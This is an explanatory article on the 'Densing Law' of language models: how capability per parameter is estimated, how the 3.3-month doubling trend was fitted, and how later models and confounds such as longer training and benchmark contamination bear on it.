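# The Densing Law: the finding that language models' capability per parameter doubles every 3.3 months

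## How a model's capability density is calculated

In December 2024, Xiao, Cai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest reported in *Densing Law of LLMs* that the highest capability per parameter among open-source language models had doubled about every 3.3 months since February 2023. They found this empirical trend, the densing law, while looking for a way to compare the quality of models of very different sizes.

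Test scores alone don't show whether a model was trained well or is simply very big. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was among the best open models of 2024, but it also has 405 billion parameters. To account for size, Xiao and colleagues trained a family of small reference models with the same recipe, and they use them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score. A model's capability density is this estimate, called its effective parameter size, divided by its actual number of parameters. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, according to Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, so a model with a density of 2 scores as well as a reference model twice its size.

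### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training runs large amounts of text through the function and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. A base model is the result of this main training, before its developer tunes it to follow instructions.

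Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for 0.9. Averaged over a text, loss is a smooth and sensitive measure that falls predictably as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as there was enough training text. Such regularities are called scaling laws. The same paper estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

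Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that has since become standard, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since no one can foresee every word of a text. This work led to a rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at about 20 tokens per parameter for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train a small model on much more text than the rule recommends, a practice known as overtraining, because a small model is cheaper to run.

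### From size to loss

Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5, 31, 106, 245, 477 and 828 million parameters. They used the training corpus of MiniCPM-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from their own MiniCPM family. The training runs used 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of about 20. The largest model's longest run therefore used about 50 billion tokens.

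Models this small mostly guess at random on serious tests, so their scores can't be used to draw a curve directly from size to score. Xiao and colleagues instead adapted a two-step method from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. One curve predicts a model's loss from its size, and a second predicts its score from that loss.

The tests are five widely used benchmarks. MMLU covers factual and academic knowledge in English, BBH covers difficult logical reasoning, MATH covers mathematical problems, and HumanEval and MBPP cover writing short computer programs. The prompts contain five solved examples for MMLU, four for MATH, three each for BBH and MBPP, and none for HumanEval. On BBH, MATH and MBPP, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

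To predict scores on these tests, "Densing Law of LLMs" measures a model's loss on answers to the test questions, given the question, rather than on general text. Loss on the answer alone is a poor measure, because the loss on a single letter such as "B" is unstable and the loss on the wording of the correct option ignores the wrong options. The paper therefore uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write reasoning steps for every test question, and measures the loss on the reasoning and final answer together. This loss is steadier, though it partly reflects how well a model predicts GPT-4o's way of setting out a solution.

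To these losses they fitted the first curve:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

The loss formula is Hoffmann and colleagues' without the constant E, which sets a floor on the loss. Worked answers surely have such a floor too, since a correct solution can be worded in many ways. If the real losses level off towards a floor while the fitted curve keeps falling, the formula will overestimate how well large reference models perform, and effective sizes will come out too small. The size of this error depends on the fitted constants, because the data term can partly stand in for the floor.

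### From loss to score

Fitting the second curve requires models good enough to answer correctly, so the data come from stronger models in the MiniCPM-3 series and from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. All of them share the reference models' token vocabulary, which is necessary because losses per token can't be compared directly between models that split text differently.

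The curve is a sigmoid, a stretched S:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, d is the score at very high loss, which is roughly what guessing would earn, and c + d is the ceiling. Lowercase l is the loss at which the score is halfway between d and c + d, and γ sets how steep the curve is. In the formula as printed, γ must be negative, because otherwise scores would fall as loss fell.

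A sigmoid suits a score that starts near chance and cannot pass 100 per cent. Two of the assumptions behind using one are that average loss is enough to predict the score and that the relation has this shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies both and finds such curves too rigid. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 of them (39 per cent). However, they measured loss on general text, and could reverse some trends by choosing a different text. Loss on worked answers to the test's own questions is much more closely related to the score, so the 39 per cent figure probably understates how often the relation is predictable here.

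Xiao and colleagues tested the sigmoid by fitting it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and holding back two with tens of billions. The curve predicted the scores of those two well from their measured loss. The published plots cover three tasks. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the technical report on a later model from an overlapping team, describes a similar check. That team fitted the curve to models with 0.36 to 4 billion parameters, and the results for held-out models with 7 and 80 billion were also close to it.

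### Running the curves backwards

With both curves in hand, the calculation goes in reverse. It starts from a model's score and solves the sigmoid for the loss that a reference model with that score would have:

L = l − (1/γ)·ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

Then it solves the first curve for the size that would produce this loss. Since that curve also depends on training text, the authors have to pick an amount, and they pick one trillion tokens, written D₀ (a choice with consequences of its own for models trained on far more):

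effective size = ((L − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. Estimating the effective count requires only the model's benchmark score, not its loss, so the method works for models from any developer, whatever their vocabulary.

The paper gives these formulas without the fitted values of the eight constants, so readers cannot use them to calculate a new model's density. Invented values can still illustrate the calculation. In this example, guessing scores 25 per cent and the maximum score is 100 per cent (d = 0.25, c = 0.75), with l = 0.30 and γ = −20. Parameters are counted in billions, with a = 0.25, α = 0.15 and the data term b·D₀^(−β) = 0.10. A score of 70 per cent then corresponds to a loss of 0.280 and an effective size of 9.0 billion parameters. If the model's actual size is 3 billion parameters, its density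 is 3.

Raising the test score from 70 to 72 per cent increases the effective size by about a quarter, to 11.2 billion parameters. Raising it from 90 to 92 per cent more than doubles the effective size, from 297 billion to 692 billion, because the sigmoid flattens near the top and a small change in score corresponds to a large change in loss. Above 98.7 per cent, the effective size is undefined, because no reference model of any size can reach that score with one trillion tokens. The real constants will differ from those in this example, but density will still be most reliable for scores in the middle of a benchmark's range and very sensitive to small changes in score near the ceiling.

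The effective size is also fairly sensitive to loss in the middle. *MiniCPM4* lists losses on worked answers, produced in much the same way, for small models trained on 100 billion tokens. In one of its two training set-ups, the loss fell from 0.3004 at 360 million parameters to 0.2805 at 700 million, a drop of about 7 per cent for nearly double the size. An error of 7 per cent in the estimated loss would therefore make the effective size wrong by roughly a factor of two.

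### Which models and which scores

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open-source base models, beginning with Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023, because most earlier open models could not score meaningfully on these tests. They left out models tuned to follow instructions because the tuning data may contain human-written examples that resemble the test questions, and because the results depend on the quality of the annotators' work and the choice of tuning method, which reveal little about the base model. There is also no settled scaling law for tuned models to compare them with.

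*Densing Law of LLMs* uses the scores in each developer's own technical report where possible. This saves work and avoids testing a model with a prompt that does not suit it. But the scores then come from different laboratories, each with its own prompts and an interest in a good result. In the invented example above, a two-point difference in score due to test conditions was enough to change density by a quarter.

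### How far the curves reach

The densest models in the 2024 paper, including MiniCPM-3-4B, have a density of about 3. MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters, so its effective size is about 3 × 4 billion = 12 billion. A reference model trained on one trillion tokens would therefore need about 12 billion parameters to match it.

No such reference model exists. The estimate comes from extending the first curve well beyond the runs that produced it:

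| | Largest reference run | Reference model implied by a density of 3 at 4 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 828 million | 12 billion | 14.5 |
| Training tokens | about 50 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 2.5 × 10^20 | 7.2 × 10^22 | about 290 |
| Tokens per parameter | 60 | 83 | 1.4 |

The problem also affects less dense models. A 7-billion-parameter model with a density of 0.1 has an effective size of 700 million parameters, which is within the range of the reference models. But training a model of that size on one trillion tokens would take over 1,400 tokens per parameter, and the reference runs stopped at 60. Every density in the paper depends on extrapolating to at least 20 times as much training text as the reference runs used.

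A factor of 290 in compute may be too far to extrapolate a scaling law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and attempts to extrapolate them have had mixed results. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then used it to predict the runs that used more. The largest of these had 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions were clearly worse than the fit on the full data, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit for benchmark results. Its forecasts for a 12-billion-parameter model were useful when the largest model in the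 fit was within about a factor of 100 in compute, and unreliable beyond that.

Meta, however, has shown on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, and with one model family that a two-step forecast can stay accurate over a longer extrapolation than Xiao and colleagues' method requires. Its team fitted the first step on training runs of up to 10^22 operations, then forecast the score of a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25, about 3,800 times as many. The forecast was only slightly too low.

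"Densing Law of LLMs" checks only its second curve, which predicts a model's score from its loss, against the two held-out models. It uses the models' measured losses and does not predict them from model size and amount of training text, which is the step that extrapolates furthest. Training one reference model of a few billion parameters on a trillion tokens would test that step directly.

The density calculated for MiniCPM-3-4B gives some reason to run that test. The method relies on a hypothesis, stated in Tsinghua University's announcement, that fully trained models of different sizes made by the same process should have the same density. MiniCPM-3-4B shares its training corpus with the reference models, yet its density is about 3 rather than near 1. Longer training and a better recipe may well explain the gap, but error in the extended curve could also contribute, and the published numbers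 are not enough to separate these effects.

Such an error does not affect the growth rate if it is the same percentage for all models. If the first curve made every effective size 50% too large, every density would also be 50% too high, and the doubling time would not change. But a percentage error that grows with effective size would distort the growth rate if later record holders had larger effective sizes than earlier ones.

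## Fitting the trend and checking the 3.3-month figure

The original study lists its models under eight families: Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi, Falcon, MPT, Mistral, StableLM, TinyLlama and MiniCPM. Google's Gemma-2-9B is missing from that list but appears in the results as one of the two densest models.

Xiao and colleagues put the density of Llama-1, from February 2023, below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from June and September 2024, both reach about 3. Llama-3.1-405B scores highly but is not the densest model. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power and training text, which usually prevent developers from optimising a huge model's training as fully as a small one's.

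### The fit

The trend line describes only the record holders, not all 29 models. At any date, ρmax is the highest density that any model has reached so far. The authors fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

ln(ρmax) = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1's release, B sets the starting level and A is the growth rate. Density doubles each time A·t grows by ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693/A.

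The paper gives two slightly different sets of results. On its first page, the slope A is about 0.007, for a doubling time of 99 days, or 3.3 months, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.93. In the body, A is 0.0073, for a doubling time of 95 days, or 3.1 months, and R² is 0.912. Rounding could explain the difference in A but not the difference in R², so the two sets probably come from different versions of the fit. The difference is small in practice, since density grows about 13-fold a year at the lower rate and 14-fold at the higher one.

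Two models are enough for a rough check of the 3.3-month figure. From Llama-1 to Gemma-2-9B, density rose from 0.1 to 3 in 489 days. That is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings at 100 days each. MiniCPM-3-4B has about the same density as Gemma-2-9B but came out ten weeks later, so using it as the endpoint gives a doubling time of 114 days. Both doubling times are a little too long, because Llama-1's density is below 0.1. The 3.3-month figure is about right for these data, but it depends heavily on the first model's density. According to a footnote in the paper, the growth rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

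### The MiniCPM example

To illustrate the law, Xiao and colleagues compare Mistral-7B, released on September 27, 2023, with MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on February 1, 2024. They report that MiniCPM performs as well or better with 35% of the parameters. For models released 127 days apart, the trend predicts that the newer one needs e^(−0.0073 × 127), or 40%, of the older one's parameters. With A = 0.007, the prediction is 41%. MiniCPM therefore did slightly better than the trend, which corresponds to capability per parameter doubling in about 84 days.

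This comparison illustrates the trend but doesn't test it, because both models come from families in the fitted data. It also involves MiniCPM, which is made by ModelBest, a company that five of the paper's nine authors list as an affiliation. That connection matters less for the overall trend, because Gemma-2-9B, from another company, has about the same density as the best MiniCPM model.

Mistral-7B is also an awkward baseline. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, measured how much MMLU scores varied across 12 combinations of prompt format and evaluation method. The standard deviation was 6.9 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Whether a smaller model matches Mistral-7B on MMLU can therefore depend on how the models are prompted and evaluated.

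### Why the high R² is weak evidence

An R² above 0.9 is weaker evidence of steady exponential growth than it looks, because a record can only rise or stay where it is, and almost any rising series fits an upward line fairly well. Suppose five record holders appeared at equal intervals with densities of 0.1, 0.12, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5. Density would alternate between rising 20% and roughly quadrupling, which is not steady growth, but an exponential fit would still have an R² of 0.93.

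The points are not independent either. Each record is the highest density reached so far, so one unusually dense model remains the record until another beats it. There are also far fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence. The paper doesn't state how many models set a record, and it gives no margin of error for A. Even with no trend, 29 models released in random order would set about four records on average, counting the first.

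None of this makes the rise itself doubtful, since a thirtyfold increase in a year and a half is too large to attribute to luck. But the R² can't establish that growth was exponential, or that the doubling time was 3.3 months rather than, say, 4. Later models are a better test of both.

### The journal version

The later journal version covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025. According to Tsinghua University, the doubling time over that period was 3.5 months, which corresponds to A = 0.0065 and growth of about 11-fold a year. The slight slowdown compounds, so over three years density would grow about 1,250-fold at this rate, compared with 2,100-fold at A = 0.007 and 3,000-fold at A = 0.0073.

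The figure barely changed when the team added 22 models and more than half a year of data, which is reassuring. But both analyses cover mostly the same period, so a change in the most recent months would shift the overall slope only a little. The same team also did both analyses.

### How small can a model be and still match Gemma-2-9B?

A more direct check is to fix a score and see how quickly the size needed to reach it falls. Gemma-2-9B, one of the record holders, is a good starting point, with 9.24 billion parameters and an MMLU score of 71.3 in Google's report. Xiao and colleagues also fitted a trend to MMLU alone and again got a slope of 0.0073 for models since ChatGPT's release, so using this benchmark shouldn't bias the check against the law.

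Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, ten months after Gemma-2-9B. The trend predicts that a model of 1.0 to 1.1 billion parameters should have matched Gemma-2-9B by then, or 1.3 billion at the journal version's slower rate. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smallest base model that matches it has 4 billion parameters and scores 73.0. The 1.7-billion model scores 62.6 and the 0.6-billion model 52.8. Interpolation between the 1.7- and 4-billion models suggests that a Qwen3 model would need about 3.5 billion parameters to match Gemma-2-9B's score of 71.3. The required size therefore halved about every seven months, about half as fast as the trend predicts.

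Differences in test conditions are too small to explain this. Within the Qwen3 family, two points on MMLU correspond to a difference in size of about 18%, but 3.5 billion parameters differs from the prediction by roughly a factor of three.

The same calculation is possible for three of the other benchmarks behind the densing law, since Google and Alibaba report them with the same number of solved examples in the prompt:

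| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B's score | Smallest Qwen3 base model to match it | Interpolated size needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.3 | 4B (73.0) | 3.5 billion | 7.1 months |
| BBH (logic) | 68.2 | 4B (72.6) | 3.3 billion | 6.7 months |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.4 | 1.7B (55.4) | 1.4 billion | 3.7 months |
| MATH (mathematics) | 36.6 | 1.7B (43.5) | 0.9 billion | 3.0 months |

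The law does well on mathematics and programming, and averaging the number of halvings over all four benchmarks gives a halving time of 4.5 months. But the mathematics result depends heavily on the choice of Gemma-2-9B, which was not especially good at the subject. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B came out less than three months later and already scored 35.0 on MATH. In the seven months between Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, the size needed to match Gemma-2-9B on MATH fell from about 1.7 to 0.9 billion parameters, a halving time of between seven and eight months, much like the one on MMLU. So most of the fast progress in the mathematics row of the table came from a difference between two companies' models in 2024, and much less from steady improvement afterwards.

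Alibaba's own summary also suggests slower progress than the trend predicts. It pairs each Qwen3 base model with a larger Qwen2.5 model of comparable performance: 1.7B with 3B, 4B with 7B, 8B with 14B, 14B with 32B and 32B with 72B. The Qwen3 models are smaller by a factor of 1.75 to 2.3, while the trend predicts a factor of between four and five over the seven months between generations. One advantage of this comparison is that the same team tested both generations in the same way. It slightly understates progress, however, because several of the Qwen3 models beat their larger partners on mathematics and coding.

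Progress at a fixed score may have been somewhat faster earlier. Mistral-7B passed 60% on MMLU in September 2023, scoring 62.5 in Google's comparison, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.9 a year later. The parameter count needed to pass 60% therefore fell from 7 billion to 1.5 billion in a year, a halving time of a little over five months, though Mistral-7B's sensitivity to prompts makes the starting point uncertain.

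### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Base models have kept improving since, but the size needed to match Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score has not fallen nearly fast enough to return to the trend. The 3-billion-parameter base model in *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, scores 70.7, just short of Gemma-2-9B. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B-Base and its successor Qwen3.5-4B-Base in the same set-up and reports scores of 71.1 and 74.2. That is a real gain, but both models have about 4 billion parameters.

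A stronger case for the law is Tencent's model with 1.96 billion parameters, described in *Youtu-LLM* (2025). Its base version scores 44.4 on MATH, 64.6 on HumanEval and 66.6 on MBPP, compared with Gemma-2-9B's published scores of 36.6, 40.2 and 52.4. It trails Gemma-2-9B on BBH, 60.0 to 68.2. *Youtu-LLM* gives no plain MMLU score for it, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, it beats Qwen3-4B-Base by 48.4 to 46.1. Even if we treat it as fully matching Gemma-2-9B, the number of parameters needed halved only about every eight months over the 18 months between the two models. A smaller model could perhaps have matched Gemma-2-9B on mathematics and programming alone, so the halving time for those skills may be shorter.

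By November 2026, small models were far behind the trend. If the trend had continued to that month, a model with only 20 to 32 million parameters, about the size of the second-smallest reference model, would match Gemma-2-9B. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) compares larger base models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU on which the Qwen3 models score within two points of their MMLU results. The best model with about 300 million parameters, roughly ten times the predicted size, scores 48.4, and the best with 500 or 600 million scores 59.3. The comparison doesn't include every small model. But even if some 600-million-parameter model had reached Gemma-2-9B's score of 71.3 by then, the halving time since June 2024 would still be over seven months.

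It is fair to test the law against a 2026 prediction, because "Densing Law of LLMs" says the law should hold "for a considerable period" beyond the one measured. The paper also warns that the benchmarks will need updating as models approach the top scores, but that doesn't explain the failure here, because 71.3 is well below the top of MMLU.

### Other measures of progress

The trend is weakest for plain factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested it on factual questions with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a doubling of density every 3.5 months should have raised the accuracy of models of a given size by about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression covers ordinary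 models as well as record holders, so it doesn't test the envelope itself. But if small models had been getting steadily more knowledgeable, the regression would surely have shown it.

Base models have also improved little at predicting general text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well they compress text, which is closely related to their loss. Google's gemma-2-2b, from July 2024, has 2.6 billion parameters and scores 7.73 overall, where lower is better. Qwen3.5-2B-Base, from 2026, has 1.9 billion and scores 7.75. The older model does better on general text, and the newer one does better on most of the code. The size needed for nearly equal overall performance therefore fell by about a quarter, while the trend would have cut it by a factor of more than 25 over the same period. This is only one pair, and gemma-2-2b may have been unusually good for its time. Still, the newer models'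 advantage is much larger on the benchmarks than in predicting text in general.

Some recent results match the original pace, though the match can depend on how parameters are counted. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model, E2B, that roughly equals Gemma 3 27B, released about a year earlier, with a tenth of the parameters. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given capability would halve every three and a half months. But E2B's 2.3 billion parameters are an "effective" count that leaves out large lookup tables (a different quantity from the effective size in the densing law). With all 5 billion parameters included, the halving time is about five months. Both models are also tuned to follow instructions, unlike base models. E2B writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes extra computation at each use. It scores 37.5 against the older model's 20.8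 on competition mathematics, but 60.0 against 67.6 on MMLU-Pro.

### Record density and size at a fixed score

The journal version's doubling time of 3.5 months and a halving time of seven months on MMLU can both be correct, because they measure different things. At a fixed score, effective size is constant, so density rises only when a smaller model reaches that score. The record density is the highest at any score, so a new record holder can be much larger than the old one.

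Record density can rise without reducing the number of parameters needed to reach a given score. On the invented curves from the density calculation, a 3-billion-parameter model that scores 70% has a density of 3. If someone then releases a 30-billion-parameter model that scores 90%, its effective size is 297 billion and its density is 9.9. The record has more than tripled, but the smallest model that scores 70% still has 3 billion parameters.

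In its announcement, Tsinghua University treats the two rates as the same when it concludes that every 3.5 months a model half the size can match the current best. That follows only if density grows equally fast at every score. The fixed-score rate is the one to use for estimating when a model as good as Gemma-2-9B will fit on a cheaper device. On MMLU, the number of parameters needed for a given score has halved no faster than every seven months since mid-2024.

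## What else could make measured density rise

Density rises whenever newer models score higher for their size, whatever the reason. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training text. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. Better text is clearly an improvement in method. More text is harder to judge, because a developer can raise density just by paying for a longer training run. Density could also rise because developers train models for the tests, or because models improve at some abilities but not others.

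### More training text

The density formula compares every model with reference models trained on one trillion tokens. If a developer keeps the same recipe but trains for longer, the model's loss falls and its score rises. Since the amount of training text is fixed for the reference models, only a larger one can match the new score. So density rises even though the developer hasn't found a better method.

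Xiao and colleagues' fitted constants are unpublished, but the constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose a model has N parameters and D training tokens, and its recipe is the same as the reference model's. The effective size N_eff is then the size at which the two losses are equal:

A/N_eff^α + B/D₀^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

D₀ is one trillion tokens, and the constant E cancels out. Dividing N_eff by N gives:

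density = (1 − G·N^α/A)^(−1/α), with G = B/D₀^β − B/D^β

G is the reduction in loss from the extra text. The table gives the resulting densities for models of three sizes, all trained on 15 trillion tokens, with three sets of constants. The third set comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the formula to 240 training runs reconstructed from a plot in the original paper.

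| Constants | A | α | B | β | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 10.2 | no finite value |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 2.2 | 6.6 | about 500,000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 21 |

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the size term A/N^α of the 8-billion-parameter model is 0.173. The data term is 0.085 for one trillion tokens and 0.032 for 15 trillion, so the extra text lowers the loss by 0.053. To match this reduction through size alone, the reference model's size term must fall to 0.120, which takes 23.1 billion parameters, 2.9 times as many as the 8-billion model has.

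That is probably the best of the three estimates for this model. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β to 0.28 made the printed formula fit even worse. Their own constants imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The original constants imply about 70. All three rows are only illustrative, because they describe loss on general text, not on worked answers to test questions, and the original runs used at most 500 billion tokens.

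The half-million in the table comes from a weakness in the formula for effective size. A reference model's loss can never fall below its data term, b·D₀^(−β), however large the model is. As another model's loss approaches that value, its effective size goes to infinity. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that value at 47 billion parameters with the printed constants, 72 billion with the unrounded ones and 235 billion with the refitted ones. Llama-3.1-405B is larger than all three, yet Xiao and colleagues give it a finite density, which is not the highest they report. Either the data term is smaller for worked answers, or Meta's recipe was less effective on these tests than the reference recipe.

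A reliable estimate of the data term is therefore important, but it can be hard to get. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which draws on about 1,900 trained models, shows that if every run in a fit uses the same number of tokens per parameter, very different constants fit the data almost equally well, and their predictions diverge at other ratios. Xiao and colleagues used six ratios between 10 and 60, which avoids the worst of this problem but may still leave the data term uncertain.

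Longer training can't explain the whole rise in density. Llama-1 trained on at least as much text as the formula assumes, so with the reference recipe its density would have been 1 or slightly more. Its actual density was below 0.1, so something other than a shortage of text must have lowered it. For an 8-billion-parameter model with an unchanged recipe, increasing the training text from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens raises density from 1.2 to 2.9 with the refitted constants, and from 1.3 to 10.2 with the printed ones. That is between 1.3 and 2.9 doublings, while density doubled nearly five times between Llama-1 and the record holders of 2024. The comparison is only a rough guide, because those record holders were not Llama models and their amounts of training text varied.

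The best reply to this objection is that a small model takes less memory and compute to run, whatever made it good. Someone who wants a model on a phone cares about its memory use and speed, and doesn't mind if the developer trained it for a long time. Training on more text also doesn't always take more compute overall. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as the older Gopher, with 280 billion, using the same amount of compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0, so Chinchilla is more than four times as dense on that test.

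### Parameters or training compute

However, training a model on far more text than is compute-optimal saves parameters but takes more compute than training a larger model to the same capability. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example is 2.9 times as dense as the 23.1-billion-parameter reference model that matches it, but it takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, about five times the reference model's 1.4 × 10^23.

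Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the model is used. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the small model saves 30 billion operations per token and makes up for its extra training after about 19 trillion tokens. A popular model can process that many, but one with few users may never reach that point. Density doesn't count training compute, so it is a better measure of progress for users than for developers.

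Estimates that do count compute show slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold per year, which is equivalent to a halving time of six months. A third estimate, based on the prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, corresponds to seven and a half months. The methods differ, but all three halving times are roughly twice the 3.3-month doubling time for density.

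Both rates could be right if developers kept training on more text. If, at equal performance, the parameter count halves every 3.3 months and training compute halves every eight, the amount of training text has to double every five or six months, which is a ninefold increase over a year and a half. Meta's training text did grow on this scale, increasing elevenfold from Llama-1 to Llama-3. So a good part of the gap between the two rates may reflect longer training.

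### Contamination and training for the tests

Xiao and colleagues concede that leaving out models tuned to follow instructions doesn't keep test-like material out of the comparison, because many developers now add tuning data during the main training of base models. They also acknowledge that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks and have inflated scores, and they plan to use newly written tests.

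Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, could raise measured density. A developer could also raise it by training a model on the same kind of task without using any test questions, for example by adding multiple-choice exercises. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much this practice matters. Xiao and colleagues cite the paper in connection with contamination.

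Researchers evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then trained every model on the same task-related examples, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar training.

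Two further experiments support this interpretation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to that of the newer models, and the advantage disappeared when all the copies got the same practice. The second experiment used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where the model's answer is usually taken to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no advantage in that format, but a clear one appeared when the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed and labelled. The newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice tests, since memorising the questions wouldn't have given them an advantage in only one format.

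A 7-point gain on MMLU can nearly double measured density. On the invented curves from the density calculation, an increase from 63 to 70 per cent raises the effective size from 4.6 to 9.0 billion parameters. Some of Llama-1's very low density may therefore come from limited training on the test format. The envelope is especially prone to this distortion, because it selects the models with the highest scores for their size, and these are more likely than average to have had the most training on the format.

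Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare models at equal training compute, so their result doesn't show how much density rose from training smaller models for longer. Even after the adjustment, newer models performed modestly better than the best earlier models at the same compute. And if almost all developers now include such practice, it can no longer contribute much to growth in measured density, which may be one reason progress at a fixed MMLU score has been slower since mid-2024.

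*Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, an online article from Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports secondhand that the trend also holds on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude leaked questions. It gives an R² of 0.953, compared with 0.934 on the original benchmarks. But a high R² is weak evidence for a trend in records, and the article gives no separate doubling time for MMLU-CF. The filtered test also can't rule out gains from practice with the multiple-choice format, which helps on new questions too.

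### Skills and facts

More efficient training may help some abilities much more than others. A method for solving equations applies to many problems, so better training could plausibly teach it to a smaller model. But the founding year of an obscure university has to be memorised separately, which takes about 9 bits if the possible answers cover about 500 years.

Research suggests that models can memorise 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with one billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such dates, even if it stored nothing else. Better training can help a model use more of its capacity or store more useful facts, but it can't keep doubling the number of facts per parameter every few months.

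This limit helps explain why *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found almost no gain in factual accuracy at a fixed model size. The study, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for founding years, or for the field and one work of a little-known computer scientist. Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions and fitted this formula to the models' scores:

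accuracy = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(parameters) + β₂·months

The law predicts that β₂, the monthly change, is β₁ × log₁₀(2)/3.5, or about +0.0129. The fitted value is +0.0013, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Over the 32 months the models span, the law predicts a gain of about 42 percentage points, but the measured gain is about 4. Even the top of the interval corresponds to a doubling time of nearly 14 months.

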